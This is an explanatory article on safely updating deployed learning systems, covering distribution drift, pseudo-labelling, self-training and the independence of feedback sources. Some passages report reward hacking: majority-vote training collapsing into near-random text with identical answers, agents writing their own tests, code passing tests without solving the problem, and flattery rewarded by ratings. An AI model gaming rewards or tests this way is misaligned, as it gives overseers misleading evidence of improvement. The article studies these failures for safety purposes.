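# Independent feedback and drift detection for updating deployed learning systems safely

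## What changes after deployment, and what counts as improvement

A machine-learning model is a program that engineers fit to past examples so that it can estimate the answer for new cases, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or a card payment is fraudulent. A model is deployed when someone uses its outputs on real cases. These cases increasingly differ from the past examples as customers change their habits and criminals try new methods. Organisations therefore keep updating models after deployment, and some systems now update themselves.

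An updated model may score higher on the measures its operators watch and still do its job worse than the version it replaced. This can happen when the measures are based on the model's own outputs, on cases the model picked, or on a test to which engineers have already fitted the model. Detecting this requires evidence about current conditions from outside the model. It also requires careful use of terms, because researchers use words such as "drift" for several different things.

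### How a deployed model is updated

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes updating as a cycle. The model makes a prediction for a new case. When the true answer arrives later, the system compares it with the prediction to compute a loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. The learning algorithm then uses the case and its answer to produce the next version of the model.

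Ground truth is the true answer, a label is a recorded answer, and label delay is the wait between a prediction and its ground truth. Gama and colleagues allow for answers that come late or never, and for new cases that need predictions in the meantime. Many products instead collect reactions, such as clicks or complaints, which are substitutes of varying quality for the ground truth. Before an update goes live, a person or an automated process has to choose between the incumbent, which is the version in use, and the candidate, which is the updated version that might replace it.

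Scheduled retraining is the simplest form of the cycle: engineers fit the model again at fixed intervals on newer data. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers who run such models in areas including chatbots, autonomous vehicles and finance. The engineers liked to automate regular retraining to protect against changes in the incoming data, but they kept releases under human control. Many released a new version to a growing share of users in stages, and reviewed and authorised each stage. According to *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025), the best retraining schedule depends on the full cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and the models' future performance, which is unknown when engineers make the decision.

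Online learning leaves hardly any interval between updates. The model changes after each case or small batch, so there may be no finished candidate to inspect. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, call such continuous updating passive because it goes on whether or not anything has changed. They contrast it with active methods, which adapt only after a monitor has signalled a change.

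A more recent form is the software agent that rewrites parts of itself. It consists of a large language model and a surrounding program that lets the model use tools, run code and keep notes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides what a coding agent can change into its assets (memory, skills, tools and context), its architecture (the control program and workflow) and the parameters of the language model. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) covers a similar range for agents in general. The agent's experience on a task leads to a proposed change to one or more of these parts. If the change is accepted, the agent uses it in later work. Otherwise, the old configuration stays.

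This differs from retraining in ways that matter for safety. A change can take effect in the middle of the task that prompted it, on very little evidence, and the deeper the change, the harder it is to identify its effects or reverse it. Success on the task also does not show that the change was an improvement. Zhou and colleagues point out that an agent can repair a program correctly but store an overgeneralised lesson from the repair, while a failed attempt may contain a useful diagnosis. They count a retained change as progress only if reusing it produces better results on later work than the agent would have achieved before the update.

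### A fraud model as a running example

In a hypothetical example, a bank's model screens 100,000 card payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It blocks 1,000 payments and lets the rest through.

| Payments per day | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Let through | 300 | 98,700 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The model thus catches 70% of the fraud, and 70% of its blocks are correct. The two percentages match only because the model happens to block as many payments as there are frauds. The bank learns whether a payment it let through was fraudulent after about 45 days, once the customer has had time to notice and dispute a false charge. On any given day, about 4.5 million payments therefore still lack ground truth, including about 13,500 undiscovered frauds. The bank sees only part of the true situation shown in the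 table, because a blocked payment never goes through and so never produces an outcome.

### Risk, and the kinds of shift

The quantity that an update ought to lower is risk: the loss a model can expect on cases drawn from a stated distribution. Write X for the inputs of a case (for a payment, its amount, merchant and time of day), Y for the true outcome, f for the model and ℓ for the loss. The risk at time t is then

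Rₜ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from Pₜ,

where E stands for the average and Pₜ for the distribution of cases at that time. If every wrong decision counts as 1 and every right one as 0, risk is simply the error rate. The fraud model makes 600 wrong decisions in 100,000, a risk of 0.6%.

The choice of loss often gets too little thought. A model that blocked nothing would have an error rate of 1%, only 0.4 percentage points higher than that of the bank's model. If a missed fraud costs the bank more than an annoyed customer does, the loss should weight missed frauds more heavily.

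Nobody can observe the whole distribution, so engineers average the loss over a sample. This average is usually called the empirical risk, as in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. An average over last year's payments estimates last year's risk. Even if nobody changes the model, its risk can change because Pₜ changes.

A distribution shift is any change in the joint distribution of the inputs X and the outcome Y, and "drift" is such a change unfolding over time. It helps to factor the joint distribution either as P(X) × P(Y|X), the inputs and then the outcome given the inputs, or as P(Y) × P(X|Y), the outcome and then the inputs given the outcome. Gama and colleagues give an example that covers the main kinds of shift. A model predicts which articles in a stream of property news are relevant to someone looking for an apartment.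 Articles about dwelling houses are relevant, and articles about holiday homes are not.

Suppose the news site appoints a new editor and the writing style changes. The input distribution P(X) changes, but the same topics still interest the reader, so P(Y|X) stays the same. This is called covariate shift, and the model may do worse because the new articles use phrasing that was rare in its training data.

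Suppose instead that a housing crisis produces more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes. This causes label shift. P(Y) changes because a larger share of the stream is now relevant. But relevant articles still read as they did before, and P(X|Y) stays the same.

In concept shift, the relation P(Y|X) changes. For example, the reader buys a house and starts to plan a holiday, and an article that was relevant last week no longer is. If the articles stay the same, no quantity of unlabelled articles can reveal the change.

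These categories overlap. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) shows from Bayes' rule that when one of the component distributions changes, at least one other must change too. Suppose fraud at the bank doubles to 2,000 of the 100,000 daily payments, but fraudulent and legitimate payments each look the same as before, which makes this label shift. The unchanged model still catches 70% of the fraud, but it now misses 600 frauds a day, and its error rate rises from 0.6% to about 0.9%. The share of blocked payments that are fraudulent also rises, from 70% to about 82%, because a suspicious-looking payment is now more likely to be fraud. P(Y|X) has therefore changed too, but only because the base rate did. Knowing the new base rate is enough to correct for this, but not for a change in how fraudulent payments look. For extreme concept shift, *Dive into Deep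 Learning* says little can be done beyond collecting new labels and training from scratch, but that in practice most tasks change slowly enough for a few more training steps on new data to be enough.

Researchers define "concept drift" in different ways. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for any change in the joint distribution, while acknowledging that other researchers treat it as one subcategory of "dataset shift". *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for changes in P(Y|X) and calls changes in the inputs "data drift". *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) notes another usage, based on speed, in which an abrupt change is a "concept shift" and only a continuous one is "concept drift". Readers therefore need to know which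 distributions a monitor compared before they can interpret a report of "no concept drift".

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Shifts also differ in how they unfold over time. In a sudden change, one distribution immediately replaces another, as when a chemical plant swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. In a gradual change, the old and new distributions coexist for a while, as when a reader of property news moves on to holiday homes but keeps going back to apartments. Many authors treat incremental change as a separate type, in which the distribution moves through intermediate stages, like the readings of a sensor that slowly wears out. A recurring change brings back an earlier pattern, as happens with fashions. A single unusual day is not one of these changes, and Gama and colleagues warn against adapting to outliers and noise.

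Fraud changes on several timescales. Cabrera Martin and colleagues give examples of new tactics that appear overnight after a policy change, techniques that fraudsters adjust over months, and patterns that return every year around Black Friday.

The timing of change determines which updates can keep up. If a new tactic appears at the bank on 1 March, the first ordinary disputes about it settle in mid-April, so a model retrained on 1 April will have no settled examples of it to learn from. Scheduled retraining handles slow change better, but slow change is harder to detect because each month looks much like the last. When change recurs, the newest data may be the wrong data to train on. In mid-February, the bank's most recent settled outcomes date from the end of December, so a model that weights them heavily will be fitted to holiday shopping. According to Lu and colleagues, research on recurring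 drift therefore concentrates on quickly finding the earlier state that best matches the current one.

### Genuine and apparent improvement

An update is a genuine improvement if the new version has lower risk than the old one on current cases, measured on the outcome that matters. In symbols, this is Rₜ(new) < Rₜ(old), with the same t on both sides. An update is an apparent improvement if it scores better on some measure but does not lower risk on current cases.

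In the fraud model, a metric can improve while risk rises. Suppose a candidate blocks only 500 payments a day, of which 450 are fraudulent. The share of blocks that are correct rises from 70% to 90%. But the candidate misses 550 frauds where the incumbent missed 300, and with its 50 wrongful blocks it makes 600 errors a day, the same as before. If the bank counts a missed fraud as worse than a wrongful block, its risk has gone up.

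A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to the update. When fraud doubled in the earlier example, the share of correct blocks went from 70% to about 82% although nobody had changed the model. If a retrained version had gone live that week, anyone comparing the figures before and after would have credited it with the gain. Such a comparison can hide a real improvement too. If the incumbent's error rate was 0.9% after the doubling, a candidate that brought it down to 0.8% would be better, but a chart of the bank's monthly error rates would still show a rise from the earlier 0.6%.

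The remedy is to judge both versions on the same cases from the same period. For coding agents, Zhou and colleagues call for running the updated agent and a frozen copy of the old one under matched conditions, on tasks held out from the updating, and reporting losses and resources used along with gains. Otherwise an apparent gain may come from extra attempts or computation, or from familiarity with the test.

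### What makes evidence independent

Such a comparison is only as reliable as the evidence it uses. Evidence, such as a label, score or test, is independent of a model to the extent that the model did not produce it, did not select it and was not trained to satisfy it.

How much a label tells us about a model's accuracy depends on who produced it. If the bank labels a payment "legitimate" because the model gave it a low fraud score, the label repeats the model's output, so agreement between them is not evidence that the model is right. A customer who disputes a charge provides information that the model didn't have. An investigator who sees the model's score before reaching a verdict provides evidence that is only partly independent of the model.

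Customers file the disputes, but only payments the model lets through can be disputed, so the model helps select the cases. Of the 99,000 payments it lets through each day, 98,700 are legitimate, so an audit of settled payments would find the model right 99.7% of the time. That audit would leave out the 300 honest customers whose payments the model blocked.

A set of test cases that played no part in building a candidate model gives a fair measure of that candidate. If engineers then use the same set to choose among fifty candidates, they select partly for how well a candidate suits those particular cases, even though none of the cases entered the training data. Zhou and colleagues describe the same hazard for agents when related tasks are used to construct updates, select among them and report the final result. In online learning, a common safeguard is to test the model on each new case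 before training on it. This ensures that the model has not already trained on the case, but doesn't establish who produced the label or who selected the case.

Independence therefore comes in degrees, and it does not guarantee that evidence is current. A test set that investigators labelled by hand two years ago may be independent of the model but still measure the risk as it was then. In a closed loop, by contrast, the evidence is new every day, but none of it is independent because every label, reward and test comes from the model itself.

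## What a model can and cannot learn from its own outputs

A closed loop, in which a model learns from its own predictions, provides labels immediately and without the cost of investigating cases. This can make the model better at some tasks. The loop fails when the world changes in a way that does not affect the inputs, and the failure does not show up in the model's own scores.

### A boundary that moves

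Suppose each case has one input, a number between 0 and 200, and every value is equally likely. A case is positive if its number lies above a boundary. The boundary was 100 when engineers trained the model, so the model flags every case above 100. Then the true boundary moves to 60. Cases between 60 and 100 are now positive, and the model misses all of them. These cases span 40 of the 200 units, so accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

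The system now retrains the model on recent cases and uses the model's own outputs as labels, which researchers call pseudo-labels. Cases above 100 get the label "positive" and cases below 100 get "negative", so the boundary that fits these labels best is 100, and the new model is the same as the old one. However often the system repeats this, the model's agreement with its own labels stays at 100% and its accuracy at 80%. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove more generally that without regularisation, a penalty that limits the size of the model's parameters, self-training can always return a model that makes the same predictions as before, because those predictions already match every pseudo-label.

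Many systems keep only high-confidence pseudo-labels. Suppose confidence grows with distance from 100, and the system drops every case between 80 and 120. The cases from 60 to 80 stay in the training set with the wrong label. Any boundary between 80 and 120 fits the remaining labels perfectly, and a learner that places the boundary midway between the two groups puts it at 100 again.

A random sample of 100 cases with true answers would expose the problem. The model would be wrong on about 20 of them, all between 60 and 100. These errors would show how much accuracy the model had lost and roughly where the boundary had moved.

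True labels help less when the new pattern depends on a variable missing from the data. Suppose the boundary moves to 60 for a random half of the cases and stays at 100 for the rest, and the data do not show which cases are which. At the bank, the missing fact might be whether a caller talked the customer into making the payment. At every value between 60 and 100, half the cases are now positive and half negative, so a model that keeps its boundary at 100 misclassifies 10% of all cases. If engineers lower its boundary to 60, it catches the positives it used to miss but wrongly flags just as many negatives, so the error rate stays at 10%. True labels would reveal these errors, but no number of them would let a model with this single input avoid the errors. Engineers would have to identify the missing fact and start recording it.

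### One set of data, two error rates

In the example with the moved boundary, the inputs look exactly as they did before. Real inputs often change along with the outcomes, but an operator cannot work out the new error rate from that change without assumptions about the kind of shift, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if the operator knows the complete joint distribution of past inputs and outcomes, and the complete distribution of present inputs, they can work out the present accuracy of an arbitrary model only if the assumptions leave exactly one possibility for the present P(Y|X). In general, therefore, learning how accurate a model is requires as much knowledge as finding the best possible model.

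Their illustration uses two overlapping bell curves, but the bank's figures from the running example show the same thing. To keep the arithmetic short, let the only input be whether a payment looks suspicious, and let the model block every payment that does. In the past, 1,000 of 100,000 daily payments looked suspicious. Now 1,697 do. The bank has no new outcomes yet. At least two explanations fit everything it knows:

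| Per 100,000 payments | Label shift: fraud has doubled | Covariate shift: more payments look suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Payments blocked | 1,697 | 1,697 |
| Frauds | 2,000 | 1,486 |
| Frauds missed | 600 | 298 |
| Honest payments blocked | 297 | 509 |
| Error rate | 0.90% | 0.81% |

The label-shift figures come from the earlier example in which fraud doubled. Under covariate shift, a suspicious-looking payment is as likely to be fraudulent as it was before, so 70% of the blocks are still correct. The two error rates are close, but the bank misses twice as many frauds in one case as in the other. If fraudsters have also changed their methods, the number of missed frauds could be far higher than in either case.

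So any method for estimating accuracy without labels relies on an assumption about the shift, stated or not. Such methods can still be useful. One by Garg and colleagues finds a confidence threshold on past data and estimates accuracy from how many new cases exceed it. On a range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The researchers acknowledge that it, too, must fail under some shifts. In the moved-boundary example, the inputs stay the same, so the confidence scores do too, and the method would still estimate 100% accuracy.

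### A limit on self-judged updates

A self-updating system only has to decide whether a candidate is worse than the incumbent, which is easier than estimating its own accuracy. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) bounds how well a system can make that decision using only evidence that the updating agent can see. The bound is meant for software agents that rewrite both a program and its tests, and the paper also reports trials of a hidden external check on such agents.

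Let α be the probability that the system rejects a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent, and β the probability that it accepts one that is worse. Let P₊ be the distribution of everything the agent can see when the candidate is no worse, and P₋ the distribution when it is worse. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same observable event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The bound holds because acceptance depends only on visible evidence, which makes it an observable event. Its probability is 1 − α for a sound candidate and β for a worse one, so the difference, 1 − α − β, cannot exceed TV.

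Suppose the agent's only evidence about a candidate is whether it passes the agent's own tests, and that 95% of sound candidates pass and 85% of worse ones do. The total variation distance (TV) between the test results of the two groups is then 0.1, so the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.9, compared with 1 for a coin toss, and at least one is 45% or more. If the system accepts every candidate that passes, it wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones and wrongly accepts 85% of the worse ones. A stricter rule reduces wrong acceptances only by adding at least as many percentage points of wrong rejections.

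When the true boundary moves, the total variation distance (TV) between the unlabelled inputs before and after the move can be zero. Suppose the current model flags cases above 100 and a candidate update flags cases above 80. The candidate halves the error rate from 20% to 10% if the true boundary has moved to 60, but raises it from zero to 10% if the boundary is still 100. Because the unlabelled inputs are the same in both situations, a system that has only those inputs cannot do better than chance at telling whether the update would help.

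The bound sets no meaningful limit when the visible evidence separates good candidates from bad ones well. Guo and colleagues stress that it does not show that an agent's own evidence is always uninformative. It also gives no estimate of TV for any real system, and operators could measure TV only by comparing the evidence with true outcomes. The bound does not guarantee that outside evidence will help, because an additional signal lowers the limit only if it makes harmful updates easier to distinguish from harmless ones. A noisy or irrelevant score may not do this.

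### Sharpening what the model already prefers

A closed loop can help when a model has an ability but uses it unreliably. A large language model that answers the same maths problem many times will give several different answers. If the right answer is the most common, training can make it more common still. Researchers call this sharpening, because it concentrates probability on answers the model already favours.

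A simple way to do this is majority voting, combined with reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a scoring rule rewards some outputs and each update makes rewarded outputs more likely. The model answers a problem repeatedly, the system treats the most common answer as correct, and every attempt that reached that answer earns a reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what happens if this goes on. Write p for the probability of the majority answer and b for a setting that holds the model close to its previous version. A complete update with this reward changes p to

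p′ = p·e^(1/b) / (p·e^(1/b) + 1 − p),

which means that the odds on the majority answer grow by the factor e^(1/b) each time. An actual training step moves only part of the way. If the same answer stays in the majority and every step raises its probability, p approaches 1.

Suppose the factor is 2, and the model gives one answer 40% of the time, another 35% and other answers 25%. After five complete updates, the most common answer has a probability of about 96%. If that answer is right, accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to 96%, but if the 35% answer is right, accuracy falls from 35% to under 3%. The formula has no term for correctness, and the rewards look equally good in both cases. Sharpening therefore works on problems where the model's most common answer is usually right.

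He et al. checked this by training a small model separately on each of 25 maths problems, rewarding confidence instead of using a vote. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model had preferred at the start, whether it was right or wrong. On the other three, training changed a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse.

### Prolonged training on majority votes

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested majority-vote rewards over long training runs. They used a mathematical language model with 7 billion parameters, found the majority among 32 answers to each problem, and compared the results with training on true answers. They measured accuracy on three separate sets of competition problems. The model's best scores essentially matched those from training on true answers, and were about double its starting accuracy, whichever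 of two collections of maths problems they trained it on.

On a harder collection of about 17,000 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training on true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then fell steeply, while training on true answers kept improving it slowly. As accuracy fell, the reward computed from the model's own answers suddenly rose. When the researchers read the outputs, they found strings of almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. If a model always gives the same answer, its answers always match, so it gets the highest possible reward. Accuracy fell similarly on one of the easier collections after more than two passes through the data.

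He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a different model and five rewards based on the model's own agreement or confidence. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition. Tuning delayed the decline, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps, and the researchers concluded that collapse is inevitable.

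*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) qualifies that conclusion. It cites earlier experiments in which training on 128 problems or fewer was stable but training on 512 or more was not. It relates the threshold to the model's initial confidence and to how strongly updates on different problems reinforce one another. Models that began with high confidence never collapsed, even under much longer training, although a confident model can still be wrong.

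Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. First, they stopped training when accuracy peaked on a set of problems with known answers. The set held only 1% of the training collection, but the stopping point was close to the best one for every test. Second, they replaced the changing majority votes with votes from a frozen copy of the original model, which kept training stable and gave comparable accuracy. Third, they trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse. Early stopping is effective because it uses outside evidence. The frozen votes prevent a model from changing its own targets as it trains, but they cannot correct a mistake that the original model made consistently. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that other safeguards for voting reduce the reinforcement of errors but leave the reward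 dependent on the model's own answers.

The term "model collapse" usually refers to a different process, in which each generation of a generative model trains on text or images that the previous one produced. Rare material disappears first. If a pattern occurs once in 1,000 examples, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it, and a successor that learns only from that sample may never produce it again. The standard reply is that this happens when synthetic data replace real data, and that developers can prevent it by keeping the real data and adding the synthetic data to them. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) likewise find in the literature that replacement and accumulation can lead to very different results, and argue that even a shrinking share of outside data can be enough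 to correct the model. But they also note that a model that exactly reproduces its predecessor's distribution has not improved. Retained data can preserve what the model learned about the past, but they contain no information about a boundary that has moved since they were collected.

### When wrong votes cancel

Training a model on its own majority-vote answers sometimes makes the majority itself more accurate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an experiment in which such training raised a model's majority-vote accuracy on 500 maths problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. This could not happen if the training only strengthened the model's existing answer to each problem. The paper's case for training on self-made labels is the strongest so far, and it rests on the fact that a model learns from many problems at once.

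Each training step adds up the updates from a batch of problems and applies the total to parameters that all the problems share. In the batches Wilson and colleagues measured, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. One wrong label therefore does little harm, but many wrong labels can do more if their errors point in the same direction. A hundred errors of equal size add up to a hundred times the size of one error if they share a direction, and to about ten times if their directions are unrelated. The useful part of the labels does share a direction, so in a large enough batch it outweighs errors that do not.

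Tests on five models compared the update that majority votes would produce with the update that true answers would produce from the same model outputs. After correction for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, yet the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true labels also preserved the update's direction, but reversing the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones did not.

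Even so, a full training run on true answers ended with a more accurate majority answer on new problems. The updates are similar at each step, but that does not guarantee the same final result. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* also identifies shared update directions as the source of problems over longer runs. In its experiments, removing the direction that updates had in common prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again.

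Wilson and colleagues studied maths problems whose correct answers do not change, but their condition suggests why a moved boundary would be harder to handle. Every mistake in that example is a positive case between 60 and 100 labelled "negative". Such errors would probably reinforce one another instead of cancelling, and larger batches would not remove them. The researchers expect a model's own labels to fail where errors are shared, as with a widely held misconception.

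### Checking that is easier than generating

A model can also learn from itself if it recognises a good answer more reliably than it produces one. Shafayat and colleagues call this the generation-verification gap. For example, finding a function whose derivative matches a given formula can be hard, but checking a proposed solution takes only a few numerical evaluations.

He and colleagues recommend checking a model's outputs with external procedures, such as running a program or passing a proof to a proof checker, because these remain equally reliable as the model changes. A system that uses them is no longer a closed loop, even if no human labels anything. However, the evidence they provide covers only what they test. A proof checker can establish that a proof is valid, but no comparable procedure can establish on the day of a payment whether it was fraudulent.

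*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) examines the strict case in which a model has to do its own checking. The model had to solve logic puzzles by working out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. Google's Gemma 3 model wrote several solutions to each puzzle, then judged each solution repeatedly. The system kept solutions on which the verdicts were consistent enough, paired those judged right with those judged wrong, and trained the model to prefer the ones judged right. In a more elaborate version, the model revised solutions it had judged wrong, and the system added a pair to the training set if the model then judged the revision right. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model using verdicts based on the true answers.

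Training puzzles involved two or three people, and test puzzles involved two to eight. The table gives accuracy after one round, with the best result for each model's own judgments.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Own judgments | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The largest of these models came within a percentage point of the accuracy it reached with true answers, a difference no larger than the variation between random seeds. Qi and colleagues describe this as 98.5% of the accuracy with true answers. But the model already solved 47.5% of the puzzles, and it obtained about 87% of the improvement available from true answers. The 4-billion-parameter model obtained about 72% of that improvement and the smallest model 13%. The smallest model often turned correct solutions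 into incorrect ones when it revised them.

More rounds helped the 4-billion-parameter model somewhat. It reached 44.1% after three rounds on its own judgments, and 44.8% when it trained on easy puzzles before harder ones. The same two-stage training reached 53.3% with true answers. The 44.8% was the best of four results that differed only in how consistent the verdicts had to be in the second stage. The strictest setting gave 40.1%, slightly below the 40.7% the model had reached after the first stage. An operator without true answers would not know which setting to choose.

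Training seems mostly to have made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve, an effect called sharpening. The model solved more puzzles at the first attempt, but the share it could solve at least once in 32 attempts barely changed. Gains were smaller on general mathematics questions, some of which had no answer that a program could check. After training on 20,000 of these, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on one standard maths test and from 84.5% to 87.4% on problems involving tables. It did not improve on a test of primary-school arithmetic. The researchers suspect that the model had trouble telling plausible but flawed reasoning from correct reasoning, though they could not separate this from the effect of using different questions.

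### Following a slow shift

Neither sharpening nor self-checking gives a model information about a change in the world. Self-training can sometimes follow such a change if the inputs move with it. Suppose the negative cases lie between 0 and 80 and the positive ones between 120 and 200. The model's boundary is at 100, in the middle of the gap. Each month, all cases shift down by 10. After the first month, the gap runs from 70 to 110, so the old boundary still labels every case correctly. A learner that retrains on those labels and puts its boundary in the middle of the gap moves it to 90. After four months the boundary has reached 60, and the model has made no mistakes. If the cases had shifted by 40 all at once, the positive ones would lie between 80 and 160. The old model would label a quarter of them wrongly, and retraining on those labels could leave the boundary where it was.

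Kumar and colleagues tested this approach by having a model classify pupils by gender in school portraits taken between 1905 and 1973. They trained it with true labels on photographs from the first three decades. It was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years but only 75% on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the latest photographs raised this to 77%. When the model instead worked forward through 14,000 unlabelled photographs from the intervening years, retraining on its own labels at each stage, it reached 84%.

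Their mathematical guarantee requires that, at each stage, some simple boundary separates nearly all the cases with room to spare, called a margin. No case may move further than that margin between stages, and the proportions of the classes must stay the same. Training must use definite labels, not probabilities, and it needs regularisation so that it favours a boundary with a wide margin instead of returning the old one. In experiments, removing regularisation lowered accuracy from 84% to 77% on the portraits and from 88% to 46% on a set of gradually rotated handwritten digits.

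Even under these conditions, errors can accumulate. If cases move by a fraction r of the margin at each stage, the loss can grow by a factor of up to 2/(1 − r) per stage under the guarantee, ignoring the error from limited data. With r at 0.2, the factor is 2.5, so a loss of 0.01 could grow to 0.39 in four stages. This is a worst case, but Kumar and colleagues construct examples in which the loss grows exponentially even with unlimited unlabelled data. Self-agreement would not reveal that growth, so a system that follows a slow shift in this way still needs true labels from time to time.

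The guarantee covers incremental change, but not a gradual change in which a growing share of cases comes from a new and very different group. When Kumar and colleagues simulated this by mixing more and more target images into the original ones, gradual self-training brought no benefit. A new kind of fraud may spread this way, growing from 1% of all fraud to half over several months, while each of its payments looks nothing like the frauds the bank used to train its model.

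## Choosing evidence that does not come from the model

To learn about a type of fraud unlike anything in its model's training data, the bank needs evidence from outside the model. It could wait for customers to dispute charges, ask investigators to check a sample of payments, or have a second model review the first one's decisions. These options differ in cost, speed, and how much the bank's model influences them.

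### What each source measures

Recorded outcomes, such as disputed charges or loan defaults, are usually what the model is meant to predict. They take little extra work to collect, because organisations tend to record them anyway, but they arrive late. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, puts the delay at days or weeks for card fraud and months or years for some clinical predictions. Payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. Outcomes also contain errors, because some customers never notice a small false charge and others dispute payments they did make. The model also affects which outcomes exist, since customers have no charge to dispute when it blocks a payment.

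Random expert review avoids that selection, because the bank can draw its sample from all payments. But experts are expensive, and their reviews reveal little where errors are rare. Of 1,000 random payments that the model let through, only about three are fraudulent. Of 100 random blocked payments, about 30 are legitimate, so a sample of that size is enough to estimate the share of wrongful blocks to within about nine percentage points. Experts also make mistakes and disagree with one another.

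A separate method can measure what the model estimates without using the model. A chemical plant whose model estimates purity from sensor readings can send a sample to a laboratory, and a bank can phone a cardholder to ask about a payment. Such checks can be as simple as a phone call or as invasive as a biopsy. The separate method has errors of its own, and it stops being independent if staff calibrate it against the model's estimates.

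Executable checks, such as software tests, take seconds and cost almost nothing, but they cover only what someone thought to test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared such tests with human judgment by having four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed the tests, after allowing for noise in the maintainers' own decisions. The AI agents had no chance to revise their work, so METR does not treat this as a limit on their ability. But anyone who took a 60% pass rate to mean 60% usable work would have overestimated the usable share by a factor of about two.

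Data on user behaviour is abundant and arrives quickly, but it is ambiguous. A customer who doesn't retry a blocked payment may be a thief, or may have used another card. Users also react only to what the model shows them.

User ratings express an opinion more directly, but few people give them, and they measure satisfaction more than accuracy. A thumbs-up can reward flattery, and OpenAI suspected this had happened with ChatGPT in 2025. Written comments are more informative and can add to what a model could work out alone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models tried to repair flawed responses with and without a user's comment. On naturalistic examples, a large model resolved 70% of the issues without the comment and 89% with it, while a small model resolved 26% without it and 53% with it.

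A second language model can also grade thousands of outputs in minutes. But its grades are only another model's assessment of what is correct, so it can miss the first model's mistakes if both are prone to the same errors.

The last three columns of the table cover the three tests of independence: whether the model produced the evidence, selected it, or trained to satisfy it. The result of the third test depends on how an organisation uses the evidence, so its column lists what a model might learn if it trained on each source.

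| Source | Cost per case | Delay | Did the model produce it? | Did the model select the cases? | What training on it may teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | Low | Days to years | No | Often | Patterns only in cases the model let through |
| Random expert review | High | Hours to days | No, if reviewers work blind | No | Mistakes that reviewers share |
| Separate instruments | Varies | Minutes to weeks | No, unless staff calibrate them against it | No, if staff sample at random | The instrument's bias |
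| Executable checks | Very low | Seconds | No, unless it wrote the tests | Usually not | Passing tests without solving the problem |
| User behaviour | Very low | Seconds to days | No, but its outputs prompt the behaviour | Yes | Provoking the behaviour |
| User ratings | Very low | Seconds to days | No | Partly, and users choose whether to rate | Pleasing users |
| Other models as judges | Low | Seconds | Partly, if the models share training data | No, if staff sample at random | Errors that the judge accepts |

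### Reviewers who have seen the model's answer

Expert review loses much of its value if the reviewer sees the model's answer first. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect, called anchoring, in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The workers assigned themes to quotations from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccination in New York. Five people worked on each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, these majorities chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When other workers saw GPT-4's picks as suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. The suggestions made workers more confident but not faster.

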